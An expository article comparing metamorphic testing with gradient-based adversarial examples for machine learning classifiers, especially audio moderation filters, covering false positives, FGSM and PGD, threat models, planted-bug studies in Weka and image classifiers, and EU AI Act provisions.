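# Metamorphic testing and adversarial examples for machine learning classifiers

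## What metamorphic tests and adversarial examples are

Metamorphic testing and adversarial example generation are two ways of finding inputs that a machine learning classifier gets wrong. Both involve changing an input and running the classifier on the result. A metamorphic tester picks a change that should not affect the correct answer, such as playing a recording a little louder, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Someone building an adversarial example searches for a change that will make the classifier err, often using the model's internals. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, while adversarial examples come from machine learning and computer security. Researchers now use both on content moderation systems, where a mistake can let a threat through or send a warning to someone who did nothing wrong.

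### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. For an audio moderation filter, the input is a clip of speech, and the simplest set of labels is "harmful" and "benign". Such a filter usually first computes a score that rises with its confidence that the clip is harmful. In Amazon's speech service, for example, the lowest possible score is 0.0 (AWS, *Transcribe Toxicity Detection*). The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter labels every clip that scores above it as harmful.

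Because the threshold turns scores into labels, a test that compares labels can miss a large change in score and flag a much smaller one. With a threshold of 0.5, a change to the input that raises the score from 0.10 to 0.45 leaves the label the same, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the label.

A classifier that labels content as harmful or benign can make two kinds of error: false positives, which are benign content labeled harmful, and false negatives, which are harmful content labeled benign. The gaming platform Roblox publishes a voice safety classifier along with error figures that can be used to estimate how often each occurs. For English, with the threshold set so that the classifier flags 1% of benign speech, it catches 67.9% of harmful speech (its recall), and 68.5% of the speech it flags is harmful (its precision). Those figures imply that about 3% of the test material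 was harmful. Per 10,000 clips, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Filter labels it harmful | Filter labels it benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Clip is harmful** | 210 (correct) | 100 (false negatives) |
| **Clip is benign** | 97 (false positives) | 9,593 (correct) |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, nearly a third of the flagged clips are benign, because there are so many more benign clips than harmful ones. This share grows as harmful speech becomes rarer. If only 10 clips in 10,000 were harmful, the same filter would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 benign ones. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports a peak load of 10,000 requests per second on the company's internal systems, so a 1% rate there would mean roughly 100 wrongly flagged requests every second.

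Lowering the threshold catches more harmful speech but produces more false positives, and raising it does the opposite. The tradeoff also varies by language. At the same 1% false positive rate, the Roblox classifier catches 75.2% of harmful speech in Polish and 29.5% in Czech.

### The oracle problem

All these figures depend on people listening to the clips and deciding which ones were harmful, which is slow work. For the latest version of its model, Roblox used 29,000 hours of speech labelled by people and 250,000 hours labelled by machines.

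Software testers faced the same difficulty long before machine learning became common. They usually test a program by comparing its output with the correct output, and they call the source of the correct output an oracle. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when the correct output is hard to determine.

Suppose a program computes the sine of a number to 100 digits. Hardly anyone can say what the hundredth digit should be for the input 1.234, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. A tester can therefore check the program without knowing the sine of 1.234, by running it on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 (about 1.908). If the two answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

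Here 1.234 is the seed input (many papers call it the source input) and π − 1.234 is the follow-up input. A metamorphic relation is the rule that links the change in the input to what should happen to the output.

Even in this simple case, passing the test does not show that the answers are right, because a program that returned 0 for every input would also satisfy the sine relation. And when the two answers violate the relation, the tester knows that at least one is wrong but not which.

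The name and the method come from Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*. They thought testers wasted the tests that passed by setting them aside and learning only from those that exposed an error. They proposed building new tests from the passing ones, on the assumption that the program still contained a bug. One of their examples is a faulty routine that looks up a number in a sorted list. When a tester searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the routine correctly returns "position 6", so this test doesn't reveal the bug. When the tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, the routine reports that neither is in the list, because it skips an entry each time it moves to the right.

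A person could check the answer in that example by eye. Another of their examples is finding the shortest route in a large network, where the answer is hard to confirm. If every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can swap the endpoints and compare the two results without an oracle. A relation can also specify how the output should change. If someone swaps two columns in a system of linear equations, the matching two entries of the solution should trade places, and the tester checks that they do.

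Chen also co-wrote *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies that combine the method with language models. The survey defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the function a program is meant to compute, one that relates two or more inputs and their outputs. In its worked example, a program labels the mood of a sentence, and replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change the label.

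### From sines to speech

Suppose that a moderation filter labels a recording of "see you at practice tomorrow" benign. A tester turns the volume up slightly and runs the filter again. The words and speaker are the same, and no listener would think the louder version more harmful, so the relation requires the label to stay "benign". If it changes to "harmful", and the seed really was benign, the tester has found a false positive without paying anyone to judge the new clip. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a change in loudness among its 14 relations, which are based on a study of 2,000 clips from social media and video platforms.

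Unlike the sine relation, which is a theorem, the loudness relation is a judgement about how people would label two sounds, and it holds only within bounds. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) states that classifying voice depends on volume and tone as well as on words. "Get over here" can be friendly at one volume and threatening at another. Shouting changes the pitch and strain of a voice, which turning up a recording does not, but a large enough boost could still change how a listener takes the remark.

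A label-preserving transformation is a change to an input that, in people's judgment, leaves its correct label the same. When a tester wrongly believes a change is label-preserving, the test can report a spurious failure, meaning a failure when the classifier did nothing wrong. Metamorphic testing therefore doesn't fully remove the oracle problem in content moderation. The tester no longer needs a person to label every clip, but someone still has to establish that the change preserves the correct label.

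### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In much of the literature, it is a slightly changed version of an input that the model otherwise handles correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to the field, defines the term more broadly to include any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

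An attacker looks for such a change in the long list of numbers that a computer uses to represent a recording. The Roblox classifier takes audio at 16,000 samples per second, so a fifteen-second clip is a list of 240,000 numbers, one per sample. The attacker also needs the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each sample, the attacker can use calculus to determine whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Together, these slopes form the gradient.

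Engineers train a model by using gradients to adjust it so that the loss falls on fixed data. An attacker instead holds the model fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input so that the loss rises. In the simplest version, the attacker shifts every number in the input by the same tiny amount, each in whichever direction raises the loss. Each shift has little effect alone, but together they can change the label the model assigns because they all raise the loss.

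Random noise lacks that coordination, so some of its shifts raise the loss, others lower it, and they largely cancel. This is why an attack that a person may not notice can make a classifier fail, even though the same classifier still works on inputs with noise that anyone can see or hear.

The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, so for a complicated model, one step along it is a good guess at the most damaging change but may not find it. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

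Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a label they had chosen, and found changes too small for a person to see. They had expected a network's label to stay the same under such small changes, since a barely visible change does not turn one object into another. They also found that other networks often misclassified images built against one network, so an attacker without access to a model can sometimes prepare the attack on a substitute. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea back to work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004, and credit Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the gradient approach in 2013.

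The original search was slow. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a single-step version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums, in which many tiny changes add up, and that any weighted sum over enough inputs has the same weakness. Researchers had previously suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks' extreme complexity was to blame. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same phenomenon in a common family of image models.

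Some adversarial examples don't involve a gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe how people evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking or blurring images. A metamorphic tester might also try these kinds of changes, so the two methods begin to overlap here.

### Two designs of audio moderation

The effect of changing a sound depends on how the filter works. A common design, the cascade, transcribes the speech and then classifies the text. Vendors seldom publish their architecture, but Wang and colleagues infer from how commercial products respond that most of them are cascades.

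A cascade can fail at the transcription step. If the speech recognizer turns a harmless word into a slur, the text classifier may correctly flag a word the speaker never said. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports that recognizers typically get 8 to 12 percent of words wrong on noisy speech, and all of these errors pass to the classifier. Worse, a recognizer sometimes produces a hallucinated transcript, which is text that nobody said.

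Better transcription would not fix every error, because the text classifier also makes mistakes. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* reports that giving several text classifiers human-corrected transcripts improved their overall performance but barely changed the rate of false positives on clips mentioning groups of people.

The conclusion that this 2024 paper draws is that refining the transcription step is unlikely to do much about that bias.

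The text stage also works without the speaker's tone of voice. "I'm going to kill you" reads as a threat in a transcript even if people were laughing when it was said. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), a study of moderation on video and live-streaming platforms, describes this as judging risky text without the tone that framed it. Without the tone, the text stage can flag a joke as a threat or miss a threat made in harmless words.

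The other design classifies the audio directly. The Roblox model takes in the waveform and outputs a score for each of eight categories of violation, without using a transcript. This avoids transcription errors and preserves tone of voice, but volume, background noise or a poor microphone can directly affect the scores. Roblox warns that accuracy may fall on segments longer than 15 seconds, and the software cuts off anything past 30 seconds.

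In a pure cascade, the louder recording from the earlier example can change the result only if it changes the transcript, because the text classifier receives nothing else. A classifier that works on the sound can give a different score even when the words are unchanged. If the label flips, a tester would therefore look for a changed transcript in the cascade and for sensitivity to volume in the sound-based classifier.

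Neither design is clearly better. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compared them on a task outside moderation, distinguishing officials from members of the public in recordings of council meetings. The two performed about equally on clean speech, and direct classification did better on degraded audio, though a stronger speech recognizer might narrow the gap. Some systems combine the two designs. Amazon's service uses the transcript together with cues such as tone and pitch, according to AWS's *Detecting toxic speech*. *AudioGuard* (2026) pairs a detector for the waveform with a separate one for the transcript. A combined system has more evidence to use, but also more components that can produce false positives.

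Much of the work on moderation filters concerns harmful content that slips through. Wang and colleagues apply their 14 relations to toxic clips and count how often the software then passes them as benign. They say less about the opposite error, which is the one that matters to the person who sent the message. They warn that speech recognition can make a safe clip look toxic, and that some of their changes could lead the software to label a harmless message toxic. What can a tester learn from a metamorphic test, and what from an adversarial example, about the mistakes a classifier will make in use, especially how readily it will label benign content harmful?

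## How the two methods differ by definition

Write f for the classifier, x for a seed input and y for the label that people would give x. A metamorphic tester picks a transformation T before running anything, for instance "raise the bass by six decibels", and then checks whether

f(T(x)) = f(x)

The check does not use the correct label y, so the tester can run it on a million clips that nobody has listened to. Instead of labels, the tester needs a good reason to believe that T does not change y.

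Equality is the simplest metamorphic relation. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation more generally as a set of permitted combinations of n inputs and their n outputs, with n at least two. A program violates the relation when its inputs and outputs form a combination outside the set. Some useful relations require the output to change. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs "must-hold" edits, which keep the correct answer the same, with "must-change" edits, such as reversing a comparison, which normally alter it. The must-change edits catch a model that repeats a memorized answer despite the new condition. Similarly, a moderation filter that labels everything benign passes every equality test, but it fails a test that splices an explicit threat into a friendly clip and requires the label to change.

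An attacker leaves the change open and fixes only its size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, and ‖δ‖∞ is the max norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. The perturbation budget ε caps this change. Their definition allows any set of permitted changes, but they study the max norm version. This time the formula includes the correct label, so the attacker has to know or assume that label before steering the model away from it.

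The single-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, which they call the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), approximates the solution in one move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL keeps the direction of each slope and discards its steepness. The sign is +1 where increasing an input value would raise the loss and −1 where it would lower the loss, so every value moves by the full budget.

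Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit. If ε is 0.06 and α is 0.02, a number can move three steps in the same direction. A fourth step would put it 0.08 from its original value, so the projection brings the difference back to 0.06.

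Both formulas push the model away from the right label without targeting a particular wrong one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula for an attacker who wants a particular label t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), which lowers the loss against t. When the only labels are "harmful" and "benign", there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal.

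### One clip, three changes

Suppose a filter scores each clip with a weighted sum of 100 features. Fifty features have weight +0.1 and fifty have −0.1, and the filter flags any clip that scores above 0. A benign clip scores −0.5, so the filter lets it through.

Suppose first that an attacker knows the gradient and can change each feature by at most 0.06. For a benign clip, the loss rises with the score, so the attacker raises each positively weighted feature and lowers each negatively weighted one by the full 0.06. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 to the score, and a hundred of them add 0.6. The clip now scores +0.1, so the filter labels it harmful.

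Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that when n features have weights with an average size of m, the score moves by εmn. The budget limits each feature separately, so the total effect grows with the number of features. Other things being equal, a model with 240,000 inputs is far more exposed than one with 100. For a weighted sum like this one, no other change within the budget adds more to the score than the single step does.

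Now suppose a tester adds random noise of the same size, moving each feature up or down by 0.06 on a coin toss. Each feature contributes +0.006 or −0.006, so the total effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.006 × √100 = 0.06. To flag the clip, the noise must add more than 0.5, which is over eight standard deviations. At least 92 of the 100 coins would have to land the right way, which has a probability of about one in six billion billion.

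Finally, a tester who has not looked at the weights applies a preset "bass boost" that adds 0.3 to each of 20 features, all of which happen to have a weight of 0.1. This adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same amount as the gradient attack.

| Change | Largest shift in one feature | Sum of all shifts, ignoring sign | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | benign |
| Gradient step | 0.06 | 6 | +0.10 | harmful |
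| Random-sign noise | 0.06 | 6 | usually −0.62 to −0.38 | benign |
| Bass boost | 0.30 | 6 | +0.10 | harmful |

The boost is five times the attacker's budget in the max norm, but all three changes are the same size when measured by the sum of their shifts. Whether a change counts as small therefore depends on the norm. Engineers who had hardened this filter against every change of up to 0.06 per feature would have no assurance about how it handles the boost.

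The boost's effect also depended partly on luck. If the boost had fallen on ten positively and ten negatively weighted features, the effects would have cancelled and the score would have stayed at −0.5. The attacker with the gradient doesn't need this luck, because the gradient gives the direction to move each feature.

Plain noise sometimes causes errors in real networks, which are not weighted sums. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues added noise to a street photograph at a level invisible to humans, according to a model of human vision. The object detector YOLO v4 then misclassified a sign as a traffic light.

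### What a failure or a pass is worth

The tester chooses a change before seeing how the model responds, while the gradient attacker chooses one afterwards. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why the order matters in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If a procedure for producing inputs does not depend on the defender's model, it amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. A preset bass boost is one such procedure, so engineers can apply it to some of their training clips and teach the filter to ignore it. An attacker who uses the model's gradients can recompute them after the retraining.

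The methods also need different levels of access to the classifier. An equality check runs the classifier twice and compares only the labels, so it suits a commercial product behind a web interface. FGSM and PGD need white-box access. An attacker with black-box access but no substitute model can estimate the slopes by slightly changing one input number at a time and recording the score. This takes 101 queries for the 100-feature filter. It would take 240,001 for a fifteen-second clip of 240,000 samples, so a black-box attacker there needs a method that uses fewer queries. An attacker who sees only labels has even less information.

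A metamorphic test run over many seeds yields a failure rate. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) use its complement, defining robustness as the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a change of stated severity. They compare the follow-up answer with the correct label y rather than f(x), so they need labeled seeds, but one label serves for every variant of the same seed. Combining three kinds of change, each at six severity levels including zero, gives 216 variants per seed.

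A model's accuracy under single changes doesn't reliably predict its accuracy under several at once. If a model gets 90% of inputs right under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third, it gets only 50.4% right under all three together, provided the effects are independent. Often they aren't, so Arif and colleagues train a second model on the results for one and two changes to predict the results for three and four. Their average error was under 7%, and they needed 60 to 80% fewer runs. Combined changes matter at least as much for speech as for images, since a phone call from a moving car can combine noise, compression and a boomy microphone.

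A successful attack on a clip, by contrast, proves that the filter gets at least one input within the budget wrong. Researchers also publish success rates for attacks, but these measure the share of seeds for which the search found a damaging change, not how common such changes are. In the 100-feature example, the attack succeeds on the clip every time, while almost none of the random-sign changes do. An operator can't use either figure to estimate how many ordinary users will receive an undeserved warning unless both the seeds and the changes resemble what users actually send.

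A metamorphic test can pass even when both answers are wrong, as with the sine program that always returned 0. If the filter flags both a friendly clip and its boosted version, the relation holds and the test misses two false positives.

When a classifier with two possible labels violates the relation, and the change preserves the correct label, exactly one of its two answers is wrong, and it may be the answer to the seed. For example, a filter that flags the original friendly clip and clears the boosted one fails the test because it was wrong about the original. This happened with Hu and colleagues' photograph, where the detector also found a car in the noisy version that it had missed in the original.

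An attack that finds no adversarial example proves little either. Mądry and colleagues state that one can never be certain a given attack has found the most damaging example. For each of five images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget, and the final losses were close together. They therefore conjecture that no attacker who relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but they grant that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

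If the true maximum of the loss were known and low enough, it would guarantee correct answers for every change within the budget. Testing a preset list of changes cannot give that guarantee. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction for testing in general, which can refute a claim of robustness with a counterexample but cannot prove it, because a proof requires formal verification.

### Properties a correct program must have

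Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) argue in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* that whether a violated relation means the software has a bug depends on the relation. They tested two textbook algorithms in Weka, a widely used open-source package. The k-nearest-neighbors algorithm labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar training cases. Naive Bayes estimates how probable each label is, given the case's features, and picks the most probable. Xie and colleagues listed relations that users would expect a classifier to satisfy, such as "renaming the labels should change nothing but the names". They then worked out which of these relations a correct implementation of each algorithm has to satisfy.

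A metamorphic relation that follows from the algorithm is a necessary property, so a violation means the code has a defect. Other relations are only what users expect. Violations of these are still worth knowing about, but they don't necessarily come from a programming mistake.

In their analysis, consistency when the labels are renamed is a necessary property of naive Bayes but only an expected property of k-nearest neighbors. Suppose k is 3 and the three nearest cases have different labels, so the vote is tied. Weka chooses whichever of these labels comes first in its list. If a tester renames the labels so that another one comes first, Weka picks a different class. This is not a defect, because the program has to choose one of the three, but a user could reasonably be surprised that the order of the labels matters.

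Deleting every training case of a losing label can also change the winning label. Other cases take the deleted cases' places among the k neighbors, and a label that won with half the votes or fewer may then lose to another label.

Weka's k-nearest neighbors violated only expected properties, but its naive Bayes violated necessary ones. Adding a feature that carried no information about the label could change the prediction. Xie and colleagues traced this to a smoothing rule that added one to the count of every label, including labels absent from the training data. In their example, with eight training cases and six possible labels, two of which never occur, each absent label still gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%, so the program can assign a label that appears in no training case. Rounding errors broke another necessary property, that rescaling the data should not change the prediction.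 Xie and colleagues also planted faults in the code. The metamorphic relations caught a very high share of them, whereas a normal-looking accuracy score was not enough to show that the code was correct.

In these terms, the loudness relation for a moderation filter is an expected property. A bug-free neural network can change its label when a clip gets louder, because nothing in the mathematics of neural networks rules this out. Zheng and colleagues call every metamorphic relation a necessary property, but they mean necessary for the function the program is supposed to compute. This is compatible with the usage of Xie and colleagues, who mean necessary for implementing a given algorithm.

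For a filter, that function is the labeling g that people would give. If T preserves g, then g(T(x)) = g(x) for every clip x. So if f(T(x)) and f(x) differ, f must disagree with g on at least one of the two clips. The filter has then made an error, even if its code does what the programmers intended. This conclusion depends on the assumption that T preserves g.

*Validation of machine learning classifiers using metamorphic testing and feature selection techniques* applies metamorphic testing to naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbors on biomedical data, and concludes that relations necessary for each algorithm alone may not be necessary when the two are combined. Someone testing a filter that merges a sound score with a transcript score should therefore analyze the combined filter again, and not assume that the relations for its parts carry over.

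### What an attacker may change

A norm with a budget is one narrow way to describe what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces". The descriptions below are theirs, but the speech examples are added for illustration.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | For a speech filter |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | A clip with an inaudible alteration |
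| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed noticeably, with the same content | The same remark by the same speaker, with heavy bass |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that people would take for a real input | Any recording that sounds ordinary |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Any insult, in any voice |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Static, tones, noise |

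In the two perturbation rows, the attacker starts from an input that someone else supplies. In the other rows, the attacker does not need a starting input, so there may be no original to measure a change against.

Gilmer and colleagues object that papers on defenses mostly study tightly restricted perturbations without naming a real security problem that has that form. They give the contrasting example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a copyright filter. The viewers will accept cropping, or footage from a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can follow the fight, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible or inaudible.

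A bass boost belongs in the content-preserving row, as do most changes that metamorphic testers apply to sound. Testers and pirates choose from the same set of changes. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, so under their definition the difference is intent, and the input itself needs no special properties. A boosted clip is therefore an adversarial example if someone boosted it to fool the filter, but an identical file is an ordinary upload if the person who posted it boosted it because they like bass.

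### Label-preserving against gradient-based

Both methods involve two separate choices, which changes to permit and how to pick one of them. People sometimes mix up these choices by describing metamorphic tests as label-preserving and adversarial examples as gradient-based. These descriptions are also inaccurate, because metamorphic tests can use changes that alter the label, and adversarial examples can be found without gradients.

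Like metamorphic tests, small-norm attacks assume that changing the input leaves the correct label the same. The attacker computes the loss at x + δ against y, the label of the original seed x. If δ changed the correct label, a high loss would not be evidence of an error. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the assumption for very small changes. They argue that digital images often store only 256 levels per pixel, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences finer than the format can record.

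Beyond that range, the assumption that the label stays the same is only a working one. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" acknowledges this by comparing training on adversarial examples to consulting a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". A metamorphic tester also copies the label from seed to follow-up, and with both methods people who check the results sometimes find that the copied label is wrong.

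Hu and colleagues propose to replace the assumption with a measurement. They would increase a change step by step until people, or a validated stand-in for human perception, detect a difference, and require the classifier to stay stable up to that point. In their street photograph, the noise remained invisible up to a variance of 0.067, according to the stand-in, but the detector was already failing at 0.001. The method gives metamorphic testers a limit something like a perturbation budget, but based on human sight or hearing instead of a norm.

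As for gradients, plenty of attackers do without them, and a metamorphic tester can run a search. Instead of one fixed transformation, take a family T_s with an adjustable setting s, such as a bass boost of any height from 0 to 0.3, and look for the worst member:

maximize L(T_s(x), y) over all permitted settings s

This is the attacker's problem using the tester's changes, and researchers have posed it for image rotations. In the 100-feature example, a boost of height s adds 2s to the score, so the label flips once s passes 0.25. A tester who sees only labels can approximate that value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Boosts of 0.15 and 0.225 leave the clip benign, a boost of 0.2625 gets it flagged, and a few more runs narrow the range further.

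Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, turn this kind of search into a general testing method. They separate the operation that changes an input from the check on the outputs, and they use the result of each run to choose the next input. The method produces pairs of very similar inputs that the classifier labels differently, and together these pairs trace the border between classes. They tried it on 10 hand-written classifiers and 48 trained models, and it didn't need gradients. The standard definition permits this approach, since Zheng and colleagues allow a tester to build follow-up inputs from the outputs of the seeds.

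Searching for the worst setting changes what the failure rate measures. At a preset setting, it is the share of clips on which the classifier fails when they are changed by that amount. If the tester picks the worst setting for each clip, it is the share of clips for which at least one setting in the range causes a failure. This second rate is at least as high as the rate at any single setting in that range, so two published figures for "bass boost" might differ for this reason alone.

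The work of Wang and colleagues falls between the two methods. Each of their relations requires the label to stay the same, as a metamorphic relation should. But they call a relation ideal when human annotators give both clips the same label and the moderation software gives them different ones. The second condition is an attacker's goal, whereas under Zheng and colleagues' definition, a relation is just as valid when the software satisfies it. Wang and colleagues also tuned the settings of their changes by grid search, which tries combinations of values. If such a search uses the software's outputs, the resulting failure rates are closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

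### Which way the error runs

Wang and colleagues warn that a changed but harmless message may get flagged. They assign this risk to research on audio adversarial attacks, which they describe as supplementary to their own work. The definitions of the two methods do not support this division.

The equation f(T(x)) = f(x) applies to both harmful and benign inputs. A violation is a false negative if the filter catches a harmful seed but misses the transformed version, and a false positive if it lets a benign seed through but flags the transformed version. Hu and colleagues cover both directions in a single requirement that, after the change, their object detector must still find everything it found before and nothing new.

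Attacks are symmetrical in the same way. Maximizing the loss lowers the score of a harmful clip and raises the score of a benign one, using the same formula with only the label y changed. In practice, Wang and colleagues also run their relations on non-toxic clips, in the retraining part of their paper.

The choice of seeds, however, matters a great deal. Applying the bass boost from the worked example to a harmful clip that scores +0.5 raises the score to +1.1, and the label stays "harmful". Because this boost can only raise scores, every harmful clip that the filter already catches will keep its label. A tester who used only harmful seeds would record a failure rate of zero, even though the boost causes the filter to flag every benign clip scoring between −0.6 and 0. A low evasion rate under a change is therefore no evidence that benign content will keep its label, and may even be a sign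 that the filter will wrongly flag it.

People who post abuse want to evade the filter, but hardly anyone wants their own harmless message flagged. Most false positives will therefore come from changes that nobody made on purpose, such as a cheap microphone, a compressed call or an echoing room. Under Gilmer and colleagues' definition, the resulting clips are not adversarial examples. A metamorphic tester can study such cases by applying preset, realistic changes to benign seeds. This makes it hard to defend the division by arguing that only a saboteur would engineer a false positive.

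Benign seeds are also worth testing because most clips are benign. In the estimate from Roblox's published figures, 10,000 clips included about 9,690 benign and 310 harmful ones. If an everyday distortion affected all of them and made the filter misclassify one more clip in every hundred of each kind, it would add about 97 false positives and 3 false negatives.

### Law and standards

The European Union's AI Act separates the two concerns by cause. Article 15 of the text adopted in 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its surroundings. A separate paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it includes adversarial examples, described as inputs designed to make the model err. A boosted clip from an ordinary user would raise a question under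 the first requirement, while the same clip from somebody probing the filter would raise a question under the second. The distinction depends on intent, as it does for Gilmer and colleagues, rather than on gradients or the size of the change.

These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they cover. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems are used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A chat filter on a gaming platform does not clearly belong to any of those areas, so Article 15 may never apply to it.

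The US standards agency's guide by Vassilev and colleagues classifies deliberate attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. This scheme doesn't cover a false positive that nobody intended. The 2020 ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI-based systems, TR 29119-11, treats the oracle problem as the main challenge and includes metamorphic testing among the techniques for dealing with it.

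## Laboratory experiments on models open to inspection

A researcher who has a classifier's source code can plant a bug and see whether a test exposes it. One who has the weights can search for the most damaging change to an input and compare it with a random change. Outsiders can do neither with a commercial moderation filter, so the most detailed evidence on both methods comes from small open models, nearly all of them for images, text or tables of numbers. Much of this evidence dates from 2010 to 2019, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The error rates are therefore out of date, but the reasons for the errors mostly still apply.

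### Planted bugs in Weka

Xie and colleagues found real faults in Weka's naive Bayes program. To measure how many faults the method misses, they also planted some of their own. A tool made small edits to the source code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, to produce copies of the program with one bug each. They ran 300 random inputs through every copy and checked only relations that a correct program must satisfy. For nearest neighbors, some relations are necessary only when k is 1, so they tested those with k set to 1.

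The relations exposed 19 of 24 bugs in nearest neighbors and 20 of 26 in naive Bayes. Xie and colleagues argue that seven of the eleven missed bugs could not have shown up with these inputs and relations, in some cases because the edited line never ran. Excluding those seven, the relations caught about 90% of the bugs for both programs.

Most individual tests still passed. On average, 3.65% of input pairs violated their relation in the buggy nearest-neighbor programs and 11.19% in the buggy naive Bayes programs, so a tester needs many pairs. A relation that works well on one program can also be useless on another. Rescaling the data exposed 18 of the bugs in naive Bayes and none in nearest neighbors.

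One of the planted bugs shows why high accuracy is poor evidence of correct code. The nearest-neighbor program measures the distance between two cases by adding up squared differences, one feature at a time. The edit changed "+=" to "=", so each feature overwrote the running total and only the last one counted. On simulated data with five clearly different classes, the correct program mislabeled 0.06% of cases and the buggy one 1.55%, which few people would find suspicious. Shuffling the features exposes the bug because it changes which one comes last. A correct program gives the same answer in any order, but the buggy one changed its answer on 7.67% of inputs. Five of the bugs in naive Bayes left its error rate unchanged at 0.07%.

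A later experiment on the same version of Weka detected a much smaller share of planted bugs. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, applied the same eleven relations to nearest neighbors, but with 709 planted bugs instead of 24. The relations exposed 105 of them, or 14.8%. Saha and Kanewala think Xie and colleagues planted too narrow a selection of bugs to represent the mistakes programmers might make.

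However, their figures are hard to reconcile. They made 609 of the bugs with one tool and 100 with another. In samples of 100 bugs from each tool, the relations caught 43.6% of the first tool's bugs and 35.1% of the second's. If about 35 of the 105 catches came from the smaller set, only about 70 came from the other 609, which is 11%. A random sample of 100 from those 609 should then include about 11 caught bugs and would almost never include 44. All these figures are well below the 79% that Xie and colleagues found, but it is unclear how far below it the true share is.

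### Planted bugs in image classifiers

In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to two image classifiers. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which learns boundaries between classes, applied to handwritten digits. The other was ResNet, a deep neural network that sorted small color photographs into ten classes.

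They could prove their relations for the SVM. One version of the program compares images only by the distances between them. Adding the same constant to every pixel of every training and test image doesn't change those distances, so the retrained SVM must give each test image the same label and, to within a millionth, the same score. They proved similar relations for shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image and for reordering the training examples.

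Two of the ResNet relations are equally exact. Before classifying an image, the program subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling every pixel value doubles both the standard deviation and each pixel's difference from the average, so the result must stay the same. An image that the tester has already standardized must also get the same result as the original.

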